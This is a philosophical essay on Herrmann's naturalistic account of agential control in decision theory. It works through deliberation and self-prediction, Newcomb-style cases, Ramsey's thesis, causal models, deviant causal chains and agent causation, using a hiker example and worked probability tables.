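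But ordinary causal beliefs often concern events that we are sure will not occur. The hiker is certain that she won't drink her stove fuel, and one of her reasons for not drinking it is her belief that it would poison her. Austerity removes "I drink the fuel" from her algebra, so the model can no longer represent this belief. Richness requires the model to include it because it is part of her reasoning. So either austerity is too strict, or it must permit causal beliefs about events with credence 0. If it permits them, the hiker who has decided to stay can also believe that she would cross if she decided to, which is all that Efficacy requires.

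Herrmann might reply that the agent's belief about the fuel is a general one, that stove fuel poisons people who drink it, and that she gives some credence to other people's drinking it. But this general belief gives her a reason not to drink the fuel only if she applies it to herself. If she may apply general beliefs to cases she is certain will not arise, then Joyce can use the general belief that people who decide to cross usually cross.

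Joyce needs more than Efficacy, though, because Efficacy covers what would follow if the hiker decided to cross, but not whether she could decide to. Here too, an ordinary causal belief may be enough. Suppose she is certain that nothing will burn in the hut tonight, so the smoke alarm will not ring. She can still believe that it is able to ring, because it would ring if there were smoke. In the same way, she can believe that she would have decided to cross if she had thought the weather better. On Schwarz's account, a decision is available to someone if she would make it given different beliefs and desires. A deterministic robot could have this ability, so the ability has little to do with libertarian free will. Hájek says only that you are able to choose the white wine, and he would need an account of this kind to show that he has not added a primitive power.

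Herrmann's appeal to austerity also begs the question in this dispute. Levi, Joyce and Hájek disagree about whether an act can still be open to an agent who is certain she won't perform it. Under Herrmann's austerity, a model contains only what the agent thinks possible, and he takes this to exclude anything she gives credence 0. A theorist who accepts this exclusion has already agreed with Levi. Joyce could accept that a model should contain only what the agent thinks possible, but say that this includes practical possibilities, even those she gives credence 0.

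Herrmann's better reason to reject Joyce's view is that it uses causal probability in addition to credences and desirabilities. An agent's credences can't determine what would follow a decision to which she gives credence 0, because conditioning on that decision would mean dividing by 0. Joyce's agent can be part of nature, but her credences and desires alone do not explain which options she takes to be open to her.

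### Deliberation without a moment of choice

Herrmann places his view between the two camps. He holds that an agent has credences about her acts while she deliberates. He agrees with Levi that once she has taken account of everything relevant, she is certain what she will do, and he accepts that she then has no choice left to make.

At six o'clock, before the hiker asks the warden, her credence that she will cross is 0.8. It falls to 0 if he warns her of a storm, and rises to 1 if he says that the sky will be clear or says nothing. At six, both acts are possible, but she doesn't know which one her final evidence will favour. Once he has answered or kept quiet, she knows which act is best, and the other is no longer possible for her. So she never regards an act as possible while knowing that another is better. In Levi's terms, the principles of choice never exclude an option that is available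 to her.

The principles are still useful, and they are already part of her credences at six. Because she believes that she will act rationally on whatever she learns, she is certain that she will stay if she learns of a storm. On Herrmann's view, she can use a principle of choice to work out how her credence in each act will respond to evidence, but no longer to reject an act that she might otherwise have performed.

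Levi thought that assigning probabilities to her own acts would make a deliberating agent a different kind of thing. In *The Covenant of Reason* (1997), which Herrmann quotes, he contrasts rational agents with rational automata. An engineer can use principles of rationality as a blueprint for an automaton and then to predict what it will do. The automaton can predict its own choices too. A rational agent uses the principles to criticise herself, by applying them to options that she might take but should not. Levi holds that she can't predict her choice while she does this. Herrmann suggests that if we accept naturalism, we may be able to see ourselves only as rational automata.

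Herrmann's hiker can still criticise herself to some extent. At six, she might suspect that she is too fond of reaching the summit and recheck whether her reasons favour crossing. Herrmann would count the result as something she learns, which could change her credence that she will cross. But once she has considered everything, she can no longer think, "I could cross, but I ought not to." Whether she has lost anything valuable depends on whether that thought ever contributed anything beyond the reasoning that led to it.

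Herrmann's position also implies that the hiker never deliberates if she expects to learn nothing from the warden, the sky or her own calculations, because she is then certain of her act from the start. In the first version of her story, where nobody could tell her about the weather, she gave crossing a probability of 0.5 although its value was 40. An ideal reasoner could be that undecided only if she had not yet calculated that value, or thought that her beliefs or preferences might still change.

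Levi may be closer to this position than his slogan suggests. In a passage from *The Covenant of Reason* that Herrmann quotes, Levi limits his remarks to the stage at which the agent has identified her values, beliefs and options well enough to apply the principles. Hájek's examples often concern an earlier stage. At the end of his paper, for example, he promises himself a glass of wine and says that he is "highly confident, but not certain" of choosing the red.

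### Making up one's mind and predicting

Liu and Price think that much of the remaining dispute is about words. Ramsey distinguished trying to discover whether something is true from having the power to make it true. For him, an agent's intention to cross is not a belief, and she comes to believe that she will cross only after forming the intention. Joyce counts this belief as part of the intention, but he says that it is self-fulfilling and that the usual rules of evidence do not govern it. So both hold that an agent reaches her view of what she will do by deliberating, which differs from ordinary prediction.

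Joyce (2007), in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, says that deliberating agents are free to believe what they want about their own actions. In a passage from the same paper that Liu and Price quote, he explains that an agent who regards herself as free need not match her beliefs about her acts to the evidence she had beforehand about what she would do. Joyce calls this principle evidential autonomy, and Liu and Price consider it more or less what Levi was defending.

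It is less clear why the principle should be true. Liu and Price imagine a coin with "The result is heads" printed on one side and "The result is tails" on the other. Whichever sentence lands face up is true because it landed that way, but that is no reason to ignore evidence that the coin is biased. So the fact that an agent's belief about her act would make itself true does not show that she may ignore earlier evidence against it.

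Liu and Price's explanation uses the philosopher Richard Moran's idea of transparency. If someone asks the hiker whether she believes that it is raining, she looks out of the window rather than examining her state of mind. Likewise, if someone asks what she is going to do, she normally considers the reasons for and against crossing, and answers by making up her mind. She could instead answer as an observer would, by looking at her past behaviour, but on their account she gives up that way of answering when she deliberates. This also explains why "I will probably cross, so I should cross" is a bad argument. While she deliberates, her view of what she will do has to come from her reasons, so it can't be one of them.

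Herrmann's view is harder to fit into this reconciliation. Richness requires the hiker to reason about herself as she reasons about anything else. She reaches her credence of 0.8 by considering what the warden might say and predicting how she would respond, as her sister could with the same information. Her reasons matter to this prediction because she believes she acts on them. Herrmann therefore objects to Joyce's claim that the hiker may ignore evidence about what she will do. If she believes she does what seems best to her, whatever makes crossing look better is evidence that she will cross.

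The two approaches give the same answer for an agent who is certain to act on her reasons, but they could differ for someone with a bad record. Vavova (2016), in *Deliberation and Prediction*, argues that Hájek overlooks the most plausible version of the view he attacks and the best argument for it. Vavova states the view as the claim that it is irrational, while you are deciding what to do, to take account of evidence about what you are likely to do. This could be bad advice for the marathon runner at the station. If she ignored her record and treated finishing as up to her, she would run on when she should take the train.

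Joyce's principle does not have this result, because he restricts it to present acts that the agent sees as depending only on her decision. The runner may set her record aside when deciding whether to run on from the station, but she still needs it to judge whether she will reach the finish. For Herrmann, her record is relevant to both questions, and they differ because she has only partial control over whether she finishes.

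## Correlation without control: predictors, helpers and the past

Herrmann leaves open whether an agent who passes his tests must see herself as having control, but he then reasons as if she must. This assumption is questionable when something merely correlates with an agent's choices, as somebody's forecast of them does. The sealed note and the helpful companion below are new examples, and readers can check the arithmetic.

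### A sealed note

The hiker plays a game at a fair. She has to open one of two boxes, and last week the stallholder put a prize worth 100 in one of them. Her credence that the prize is in either given box is 0.5. With probability 0.8 she will glimpse the prize before she chooses, and otherwise she will pick at random. Yesterday a predictor wrote down his prediction of which box she would open and sealed it in an envelope. He is right 95% of the time, whichever box she opens and whichever box holds the prize. She knows all this.

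Given that the left box pays, her credences are as follows.

| | Note says "left" | Note says "right" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| She sees the prize and opens left | 0.76 | 0.04 | 0.8 |
| She sees nothing and opens left | 0.095 | 0.005 | 0.1 |
| She sees nothing and opens right | 0.005 | 0.095 | 0.1 |
| Total | 0.86 | 0.14 | 1 |

So her credence that the note says "left" is 0.86 given that the left box pays, and 0.76 / 0.8 = 0.95 given that she learns that it does. It is also more desirable that the note says "left", because this is a sign that she wins.

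Note says "left": 100 × (0.76 + 0.095) / 0.86 ≈ 99

Note says "right": 100 × (0.04 + 0.005) / 0.14 ≈ 32

The same holds for "right" if the right box pays. If she learns nothing, both notes are worth 90, so the tie is not an exception. The hiker therefore passes the weak test, so by that test she has partial control over what somebody wrote yesterday.

If the predictor were replaced with a camera that photographs her choice but shows the wrong box one time in twenty, the table would stay the same. But this time we would say that she has some control over what the photograph shows. So we can't tell from these figures whether they reflect an effect of her choice or an earlier sign of it.

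Herrmann's surgical version of the test does exclude the note, but only narrowly. It requires the desirability of "left" to stay the same when she learns where the prize is, whereas that desirability rises from 99.4 to 100. Hikers with complete control over crossing can also fail this requirement, so failing it doesn't show that control is missing.

The exclusion also disappears if she is certain that the predictor never makes mistakes. In each of her possible worlds, "The note says left" and "I open the left box" are then both true or both false, so they are the same proposition in her algebra. That proposition passes even the strong test. Because the two are the same proposition, no condition on her credences and desirabilities could give her control over her choice without also giving her control over the note.

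### A helpful companion and a curious sister

Suppose the hiker's credence that a storm will hit the hut tonight is 0.4, and the warden warns her of half the storms and otherwise says nothing. Closed shutters are worth 0 to her in any weather. Open shutters are worth −50 in a storm and 20 on a clear night, because she likes the air. She never asks her companion to do anything, but he watches her face and closes the shutters if he sees that she has heard of a storm. Otherwise he leaves them open.

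By the strong test, she has complete control over the shutters. If she learns of a storm, closed shutters are more desirable than open ones, and she is certain that the shutters will be closed. If she hears nothing, open shutters have a desirability of (0.2 × (−50) + 0.6 × 20) / 0.8 = 2.5 and closed ones 0, and she is certain that the shutters will stay open.

One could accept this result, since her arm also moves when she has reason to move it, without her having to ask. But suppose the companion never looks at her. He overhears the warden and happens to want whatever she wants. Her credences about storms, warnings and shutters are the same as before, so she still passes the test, even though he would do the same if she were asleep.

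Blackbox desirability promoting, which requires U(L(E)) to exceed U(E), is even easier to satisfy without control. Herrmann mentions people who meet it just because they enjoy knowing things, and the hiker's sister in the valley might be one of them. A storm is worth −50 to her and clear weather 0, and she can't affect the weather. She likes to be kept informed, so hearing of a storm adds 5. Her radio announces half the storms, independently of anything else, and is otherwise silent.

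| What she learns | U(L(E)) | U(E) |
|---|---|---|
| Storm | −45 | −47.5 |
| Nothing | −12.5 | −19 |

She meets the condition in the first row because she enjoys being told, and in the second because silence is a good sign. Herrmann would like to separate this intrinsic value of knowledge from its usefulness, but the condition uses only total desirability, which combines the two.

### What an evidentialist can accept

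Someone who follows the evidential rule might accept that an agent can control the sealed note. Newcomb's problem shows what follows from accepting this. A transparent box contains a thousand dollars. An opaque box contains a million if a reliable predictor foresaw that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if he foresaw that she would take both. The agent knows this arrangement, and the predictor has already filled the boxes when she chooses.

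Suppose he is right 99% of the time. The evidential value of taking one box is 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000, and that of taking both is 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = 11,000, so the evidential rule favours taking one box. The causal rule favours taking both, because her choice can't alter the contents, and taking both gets her a thousand dollars more whatever they are.

Strictly speaking, Herrmann's conditions don't give the agent control over whether the million is in the box. They require that something she might learn would make an empty box better news than a full one, and in the usual story nothing she might learn would do that. Her lack of control therefore has nothing to do with when the predictor filled the box. An evidentialist still gives up a thousand dollars for the sake of a fact that somebody else settled earlier.

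Arif Ahmed is the best-known recent defender of taking one box in Newcomb's problem. Weirich (2015) reviews his 2014 book, *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, under the same title. Ahmed points out that people who take one box end up richer on average. Causal theorists usually reply that the predictor rewards irrationality. They accept that it would be rational to become a one-boxer before the prediction, if one could, but deny that this makes taking one box rational afterwards.

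The two sides also cannot settle the matter by appealing to the principle of dominance, which forbids choosing an option that is worse than another in every state of the world. Ahmed applies the principle only when the states are evidentially independent of the options, whereas causal theorists require causal independence. Each side has therefore already decided which facts to treat as fixed when the agent chooses, which is close to deciding what she controls.

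In Ahmed's case Betting on the Past, Alice must take one of two bets on P, the proposition that the past state of the world was such as to cause her to take the second bet now.

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| First bet | 10 | −1 |
| Second bet | 1 | −10 |

Alice is highly confident that her choice is free and determined. Taking the second bet is strong evidence for P, so by the evidential rule she should take it and expect to gain a dollar. By the causal rule she should take the first, which pays nine dollars more whether P is true or false. Ahmed thinks intuition favours the second bet. An evidentialist who welcomes control over a sealed note has little reason to deny Alice control over P. Ahmed titles one section of *Evidence, Decision and Causality* "The openness of the past".

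Austerity affects this dispute, although elsewhere it is neutral between the two rules. If Alice is certain that her choice is determined, she gives credence 0 to taking the first bet when P is true and to taking the second when P is false. An austere model leaves out both cases, and with them the 10 and the −10 in the table. Only a gain of one dollar and a loss of one dollar remain, so the causal argument for the first bet cannot be stated. Anyone who thinks that argument deserves an answer should hesitate to adopt austerity.

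The essay *Can you control the past?*, which is sympathetic to a kind of "acausal control", describes the two rules as using different types of "if". Herrmann's conditions use only the evidential type, which lets the probability of past facts vary with the act, so they unsurprisingly extend control to the past.

Causal theorists also need a notion of control. In Ahmed's Newcomb Insurance case, the transparent box is empty, and the opaque one contains 100 dollars if and only if the predictor foresaw one-boxing. The agent takes one box or both, then must bet on whether the prediction was right. Betting that it was right wins 25 dollars or loses 75, and betting that it was wrong wins 75 or loses 25. An agent who follows the causal rule may take both boxes and then bet that the prediction was right. With the contents held fixed, she would have done better to take one box and bet that the prediction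 was wrong.

| | He foresaw one box | He foresaw both |
|---|---|---|
| Take both, bet "right" | 100 − 75 = 25 | 0 + 25 = 25 |
| Take one, bet "wrong" | 100 − 25 = 75 | 0 + 75 = 75 |

Weirich answers that the agent directly controls only the choice she is now making. She controls the sequence indirectly, so she should judge it by the choices in it. This is a reasonable defence, but it relies on a distinction between direct and indirect control, and a naturalist would want to know what in the agent's credences and desires corresponds to that distinction.

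### Ramsey's thesis

Frank Ramsey suggested a way to keep the past out of an agent's control. In a 1929 passage that Herrmann quotes, Ramsey says that any present volition of ours "is (for us) irrelevant to any past event". Other people can treat the volition as a sign of the past, and so can we later, but not while we are choosing.

If the thesis is a rule for what to believe, it solves the problem of the sealed note. The hiker must not treat opening the left box as evidence that the note says "left", so learning where the prize is will not make that note any more likely. But she then has to ignore the predictor's record, while her sister, who knows the same things, may rely on it. This conflicts with the purpose of Richness, which was supposed to stop an agent from reasoning about herself by special rules.

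Herrmann also considers leaving the hiker's beliefs alone and adding a condition to the test. She would then control a partition only if her credences in its members were independent of everything in the past. The note fails this condition, as it should, but so does her own choice. The stallholder hid the prize last week, and her credence that she will open the left box is 0.9 given that he put it there and 0.1 given that he put it in the right one. Most of what anyone learns is about how things already are, so an agent who responds to what she learns will nearly always make choices that are correlated with the past. The added condition therefore excludes the responsiveness that the tracking conditions are meant to detect.

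A defender might apply the thesis only to what is still undecided once the agent has learned everything she will learn. On Herrmann's view, only ties are left by then. He calls the thesis "far too restrictive" and endorses Ahmed's arguments against it.

In *A dutch book against CDT?*, Schwarz gives what he considers the best argument for the thesis that Ahmed discusses. While an agent deliberates, "What will I do?" is supposed to be the same question as "What should I do?". A gambling addict knows that she has often given in to temptation. Her record is no reason to gamble, so it can't bear on what she should do, and therefore can't bear on what she will do. Ahmed answers that "I will gamble" can express either a prediction or an intention, and that only the intention has to be unaffected by facts that give her no reason to gamble.

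Schwarz is unsure about that answer but rejects the argument anyway. The two questions clearly differ at the start of deliberation, and they can still differ at the end if the agent doubts her own rationality. He adds that the addict's known history doesn't matter, since decision theory needs only hypotheses about the past to be relevant. The hypothesis that a reliable predictor foresaw one-boxing makes one-boxing likely without being a reason to do it.

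Ahmed's second objection concerns what happens when a choice becomes part of the past. In his case Psycho Insurance, an agent can press a button. Pressing it loses her a dollar if a reliable predictor foresaw that she would, and wins her a dollar if he didn't. Afterwards, but before she learns what he predicted, she can bet that he was right, winning $0.50 if he was and losing $1.50 if he wasn't.

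| | He foresaw pressing | He foresaw not pressing |
|---|---|---|
| Press and bet | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Press, don't bet | −1 | 1 |
| Don't press, bet | −1.50 | 0.50 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

Suppose she obeys Ramsey's thesis, and her credence that he foresaw pressing is 0.6 whatever she does. She knows that once she has acted, she will trust the predictor again and take the bet. Not pressing is then worth 0.6 × (−1.50) + 0.4 × 0.50 = −0.70, and pressing is worth −0.50, so she presses. Once her act is in the past, she may treat it as a sign of what he foresaw, so she bets and is certain to lose 50 cents. She would have lost nothing by neither pressing nor betting. In the abstract of a talk, *Causal Decision Theory and the agent's perspective*, Ahmed makes the general complaint that separating an agent's view of her acts from an observer's is counterproductive because it implies dynamic inconsistency.

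Ahmed extends the objection to the causal rule, but Weirich notes that the rule doesn't depend on the thesis. On Schwarz's preferred version of the rule, the agent changes her credence about the prediction as her inclination changes, and settles on the best equilibrium. Once she is confident that she won't press and that the predictor foresaw this, she bets and expects to win 50 cents. She avoids the loss because she treats her own inclination as evidence about a past prediction. Someone who follows Ramsey can't treat it that way, so the case counts against the thesis more than against the causal rule.

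### A causal version of tracking

Herrmann thinks Ramsey's thesis is best understood as an early attempt to bring causal thinking into decisions. He therefore suggests a more direct remedy, replacing the conditional probabilities in his conditions with causal ones. He favours Joyce's way of calculating them by imaging, which shifts probability to the most similar worlds where the supposition is true.

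He doesn't work this out, but the hiker's table shows how it might go. We start with her credences given that the left box pays, and suppose that she is made to see the prize. She already sees it in the first row. In the other two rows she sees nothing, so we move their probability to worlds where she sees the prize and opens the left box. We count worlds with the same past as most similar, so we leave every note as it is.

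| | Before the supposition | After it |
|---|---|---|
| She opens left | 0.9 | 1 |
| The note says "left" | 0.86 | 0.76 + 0.095 + 0.005 = 0.86 |

Seeing the prize now makes a difference to her choice but none to the note, so she controls only her choice.

Herrmann leaves open whether the desirabilities should become causal too. If they do, the note also fails the other clause. Supposing that the note reads "left" does not change the agent's choice, so each possible note is worth 90 given that the left box pays.

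The remedy works because we said which worlds are most similar. We held the note fixed and changed what the hiker opens, but nothing in her credences or desires required this. Skyrms's way of calculating causal probability doesn't avoid the problem. It averages over hypotheses about the factors outside the agent's influence, so to use it we must already have specified what she doesn't control.

Imaging also fails in an austere model if the predictor is infallible. Suppose the agent's credence, given that the left box pays, is 0.9 that she opens left and the note says "left", and 0.1 that she opens right and it says "right". When we suppose that she sees the prize, the 0.1 has to move to a world where she opens left, and in every such world she thinks possible, the note says "left". Her credence that the note says "left" therefore rises from 0.9 to 1, and the model again gives her control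 over the past. Holding the note fixed would require a world in which the predictor is wrong, but the austere model excludes such worlds because she gives them credence 0.

The case where the companion reads the hiker's face satisfies the causal version, since her learning of the storm causes him to close the shutters. To deny that she controls the shutters, we have to require the causal route to run through her own decision, but deciding was one of the things the account was supposed to explain. In the case where the companion overhears the warden, the result again depends on similarity between worlds. In the nearest world where she hears of a storm, the warden might speak, so that her companion hears too, or the news might reach only her.

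### Does causation presuppose agency?

Using causation to explain control may raise a deeper problem. Peter Menzies and Huw Price argued in 1993 that the ordinary notion of cause is essentially connected with our ability to intervene in the world as agents. They compared causation to colour. On a familiar view, to be red is to look red to normal observers in standard conditions. This view explains "red" through our experience of seeing, and Menzies and Price proposed to explain "cause" similarly, through our experience of acting. If they are right, explaining control by causation is circular, because causation is itself explained by agency.

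Their own theory faced a similar objection, because bringing something about already seems to be a causal notion. They replied that we can learn what bringing about is by ostension, as a child learns "looks red" from samples. Everyone has achieved one thing by doing another, and people can recognise such cases before they have any causal concept. Price (2014), in *Causation, Intervention and Agency*, still thinks this works as an account of how we acquire the concept, but concedes that it would not satisfy someone who wanted to know what a world must contain for there to be causes. Building causation out of agency would not answer that question, because agency is itself a kind of causation.

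The ostensive reply would not help Herrmann much. It explains how an agent understands causation by appealing to her familiarity with acting, but Herrmann wants to explain what it is for her to see herself as acting. A bare acquaintance with one's own agency looks very much like an agent-level primitive.

Price now prefers to describe his project as anthropology. He wants to explain why creatures in our situation came to think and speak in causal terms, and gives up trying to reduce causation to something else. The theorist may use causal language to describe what these creatures do, provided that the creatures don't need such language themselves in order to start. This keeps Price's theory from being circular. A naturalist about control could likewise use causal terms to describe an agent who lacks them. But Herrmann's naturalism is first-personal, so what is up to the agent has to be marked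 in her own model, and an observer's causal knowledge can't replace that.

The original tracking conditions contain no causal terms, but they cannot on their own supply the notion of agency from which Price's creatures derive their idea of a cause. Creatures who used those conditions would conclude that they bring about the contents of sealed notes. To avoid that conclusion, they would need some further way to tell effects from signs, which is what the causal notion was meant to provide.

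Newcomb's problem illustrates this difficulty, and Price (2011) uses such cases in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence* to argue for a modest subjectivism about causation. In a commentary on the philosopher Jenann Ismael, Price also asks whether "a self-referential observer" is necessarily an agent, and considers the possibility that causal thinking doesn't depend on agency. Herrmann's richness requirement produces such an observer. The sister in the valley has beliefs about herself and about storms, but it doesn't follow that she controls the weather.

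### Ismael's causal models

If causal thinking doesn't depend on agency, there is no circle. Interventionist accounts of causation support this possibility. They explain what it is for X to cause Y by what happens to Y under an intervention on X. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes an intervention as an appropriately exogenous causal process with no essential connection to human action, so a gust of wind could be one. These accounts still explain causal claims in causal terms, but they do so without referring to agents.

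Ismael uses this framework to study freedom. In *Causation, Free Will, and Naturalism* she addresses the problem of free will under the deterministic laws of Newtonian physics, and *Causal Content and Global Laws* presents the interventionist framework as an account of what causal claims mean. Herrmann mentions her work as an alternative to his own, saying that she uses causal models while he uses only the agent's forward-looking probabilities.

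A causal model consists of variables and, for each one, a rule that gives its value, or the probabilities of its values, from its direct causes. In the game at the fair, the hiker's choice depends on where the prize is and whether she sees it, and the note depends on what the predictor knew yesterday. To represent an intervention on her choice, we replace the rule for her choice with a fixed value, such as "left", and keep the other rules. The note stays the same because its rule doesn't include her choice. In the version with the camera, her choice is part of the rule for the photograph, so the photograph changes. The model therefore distinguishes the two cases, which her original table could not do.

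It also works when the predictor is infallible. Even if the hiker is certain that the note and her choice agree, the rules cover combinations to which she gives credence 0, so they still determine what would be written on the note if something else made her open the other box. We can also represent an intervention in which only the hiker learns about the storm, so that her companion, who would otherwise overhear the warden, does not react.

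Price has argued that even on an interventionist account, the distinction between cause and effect is perspectival. Ismael (2015), in *How do causes depend on us?*, replies by distinguishing ways in which our concepts might depend on us. A theorist who uses causal models to explain control needs to know which kind of dependence is involved. If causal concepts merely suit creatures who act, the theorist can safely use them to say what such creatures control, but if the direction of causation itself comes from an agent's point of view, the explanation is circular again.

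Herrmann could add causal models to his account by letting the hiker have credences about which of them is correct. This would fit richness, since people do reason about causes. But he would have to relax austerity so that the models could represent what would happen in cases she is certain will not arise. He could then no longer claim to derive control from only her credences in what she thinks possible and the desirability of those things.

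## What is lost if the agent is only credences and desires

Even with the right causal models, we could learn from the hiker's credences and desires only which events she thinks depend on which. Many philosophers of action would object that this account leaves out the hiker, because it describes states inside her and their effects but never describes her doing anything.

### Reasons as causes

Donald Davidson gave the standard naturalistic account of action in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963). Suppose the hiker wants to visit a friend in the next valley and to impress the warden, and believes that crossing would achieve both. Either desire would justify crossing, but she may cross because of only one. Davidson argued that this "because" is causal. She acts for a reason when a desire, together with a belief about how to satisfy it, causes her to act. Davidson's view suits a reductive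 account because it needs no power of choice besides the belief and the desire.

In *Freedom to Act* (1973), Davidson showed that being caused by a belief and a desire is not enough to make a movement intentional. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that letting go would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His belief and desire have caused the movement that satisfies the desire, but he has not let go intentionally. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. Shepherd, in *The Contours of Control*, retells another of Davidson's examples, in which the deviation comes later. A man shoots at his enemy and misses, but the noise frightens a herd of pigs, which trample the enemy to death.

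Herrmann's tracking conditions do not mention causes, but we can adapt the climber example to them. Suppose the climber's fingers have frozen around the rope. He can't open them at will, but he knows that a bad fright always makes them open. The anchor that holds both men may be failing. If it is, there is a 50% chance that he will notice and be terrified.

| | Credence | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor failing, he notices, his hand opens | 0.1 | −50 |
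| Anchor failing, he doesn't notice, his hand stays shut | 0.1 | −100 |
| Anchor sound, his hand stays shut | 0.8 | 0 |

If he learns that the anchor is failing, an open hand is more desirable than a shut one, and he is certain that his hand will open. If he learns nothing, a shut hand has a desirability of about −11 and an open one −50, and he is certain that his hand will stay shut. So he passes the strong test for complete control over whether his hand opens, even though he knows that he can't open it. Replacing conditional probability with causal probability would not help, because learning about the anchor causes his hand to open.

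### Success across many circumstances

Shepherd thinks philosophers have struggled to analyse deviance because they have lacked an account of control. His example is Frankie, a hopeless batter who shuts his eyes, swings wildly and hits a home run. Frankie intended to hit one, and his intention caused the swing, but he would hardly ever manage it again. On Shepherd's account, someone's degree of control over carrying out an intention is his success rate across a large, well-chosen set of circumstances in which he tries. If a darts player hits the bullseye in 11 cases out of 100 and lands within an inch of it in 46, his degree of control is 0.11 for hitting the bullseye and 0.46 for landing within an inch. Across these cases, we can vary only his own condition, such as how tired he is, or vary the venue and the darts as well.

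Shepherd then defines non-deviant causation. An agent's behaviour must fall within his normal range across the set, and it must result from the causal pathways that normally produce his successes. The noise of a rifle rarely leads to pigs killing someone, so that case is deviant.

The climber with frozen fingers is harder to exclude, because fright opens his hand every time. If every case in the set has a failing anchor, fright is the normal pathway. But suppose we add cases with a broad ledge just below the other man, so that letting go would be safe and welcome. Nothing frightens the climber in these cases, so his hand stays shut, and across the wider set he often fails to let go.

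Herrmann can borrow this idea without adding anything to the agent's credences and desires. If the climber thinks he might notice a ledge, he fails the strong test, because learning of the ledge would make it best to open his hand, and his hand would not open. He passed earlier only because there was so little for him to learn in the story. We could therefore require credence to follow desirability across a wide range of possible evidence.

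However, Shepherd's theorist chooses the circumstances and may include some the agent has never considered. Austerity limits Herrmann to what the agent thinks possible, so this test can't be applied to a climber who is certain that there is no ledge. Shepherd also lets a desire, rather than an intention, set the goal, which suits a theory of credences and desires, but he counts only cases in which the agent tries to reach it. This leaves trying unexplained, and the normal pathways in his account are causal.

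### Velleman's missing agent

David Velleman argued in *What Happens When Someone Acts?* (1992) that something is missing even when the causal chain is normal. In his example, a man meets an old friend to settle a minor quarrel. He grows angry, his remarks become harsher, and the friendship ends. Later he realises that old grievances had led him to decide, without noticing, to break with his friend, and that this decision had made his remarks harsher. His desires caused the decision, which caused what he said, but it seems to him that his resentment was speaking, not he.

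Velleman explains the agent's role in action without appealing to a special power. On his account, we expect the agent to consider competing motives and add force to the one that gives the better reason. He attributes this role to a desire to act in accordance with reasons. A person can step back from resentment and ask whether to act on it, but he can't step back from this desire in the same way, because it is what motivates him to ask. Velleman thinks that when this desire helps produce behaviour, we may say that the agent helps produce it.

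Explaining the agent's role by a desire to act on the better reason is still reductive, since it adds only another desire. But people often act against what they take to be the better reason, and this explanation has trouble counting them as the agents of those actions. A smoker who lights a cigarette while thinking that she shouldn't is surely the one who lights it.

Herrmann's framework could include Velleman's desire to act on one's reasons by giving "I act on my reasons" a high desirability. But Velleman needs this desire to strengthen some motives against others, and Jeffrey's theory leaves out how an agent's desires affect one another. If the angry man had known himself well enough to predict the effect of each new grievance, his credence that the friendship would end could have perfectly tracked how desirable he found ending it. He would then have been in control according to the tracking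 conditions, but would still have felt like a bystander.

### The agent as a cause

Roderick Chisholm thought that no arrangement of beliefs and desires could make an action up to the agent. His argument in *Human Freedom and the Self* (1964) begins with a dilemma. If the hiker's beliefs and desires caused her to cross, and earlier events caused those beliefs and desires, then her crossing was up to whatever produced them. If nothing caused her to cross, it was up to nobody. Chisholm concludes that if it was up to her, she herself must have caused it, rather than any event inside her.

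In *A Metaphysics for Freedom* (2012), Helen Steward argues that to act is to settle how something will go, and that both people and many other animals do this. When the hiker turns left at a fork, she seems to settle at that moment which path she takes. If earlier events had already fixed her path, she had nothing left to settle. This is probably the best argument for an irreducible agent, because it starts from a feature of ordinary action and needs no theory of the soul.

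The best-known objection to treating agents as causes is C. D. Broad's, which concerns timing. The hiker exists all morning, so if she causes her first step at four minutes past seven, and no change in her does, nothing explains why she took it then. If we add that she had just seen the clouds lift, we are explaining the timing by an event rather than by her. Another objection concerns chance. If she could have either crossed or stayed with exactly the same history, character and reasons, calling her the cause doesn't explain why she crossed, because she would equally have been the cause if she had stayed. Timothy O'Connor replies that an agent's reasons make some choices more probable without causing them.

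If O'Connor is right, an agent who believes in this power can have the same credences as one who thinks that neurons alone produce her choices. Both may be certain that they will stay if the warden warns them of a storm, so either both pass Herrmann's tests or both fail. This supports Herrmann's claim that an agent can see herself as in control without believing in a special power. It doesn't show that nobody has such a power, and it doesn't affect Steward's argument, which is about whether anything remains to be settled, not what the agent expects.

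### What she should have done

Herrmann's account has no moment at which the agent really could have done otherwise, so he has to explain why people say "I should have done B". His first example is a remark to a friend who has made a poor move in a board game: "You should have played B, because of C." The speaker is pointing out a fact, C, that would have put B above the friend's actual move if she had taken it into account. The remark prepares her for similar positions, and she can answer that she knew about C but another fact outweighed it.

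His other example has two rooms, one with 100 dollars in it and one with nothing. You enter room A, find it empty, and say that you should have chosen B. You then face another pair of rooms. If you think there is an 80% chance that the money is on the same side as before, the room on B's side is now worth 80 dollars to you and the other 20, so you have learned something from the remark. If a fair coin places the money each time, both new rooms are worth 50 dollars whatever you found in the first, yet most people would still say that they should have chosen B. Herrmann calls such talk a heuristic that approximates learning about future choices, so he can treat the remark in the coin case as a habit carried over from cases where it helps. That may explain why we make the remark, but it doesn't explain what we mean by it.

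He places his account in the compatibilist tradition, which he traces to Hume. On the classical version, an act is free if the agent's own desires cause it and unfree if something outside the agent does. More recent compatibilists, such as John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, hold that a responsible agent must be able to recognise reasons and respond to them. The tracking conditions resemble this requirement seen from the agent's perspective.

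Compatibilists can also question whether responsibility requires the ability to do otherwise. In a kind of case Harry Frankfurt introduced in 1969, a man wants the hiker to cross and will force her to if she is about to stay. She crosses for her own reasons, and he never interferes. She could not have stayed, but she seems just as responsible as if he had not been there. If she doesn't know about him, his presence doesn't affect whether she meets Herrmann's conditions. If she does know, she is certain that she will cross and so loses control as Herrmann defines it, even if she crosses for the same reasons.

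In a 2007 article that Herrmann quotes, Spohn calls the conflict between free will and a world of law or chance an antinomy. He holds that an adequate notion of freedom has to go together with human dignity, responsibility and blame, including their legal consequences, and he rejects defining a free act as one with the right kind of cause. Herrmann answers that he does not share these commitments and needs only a notion of control.

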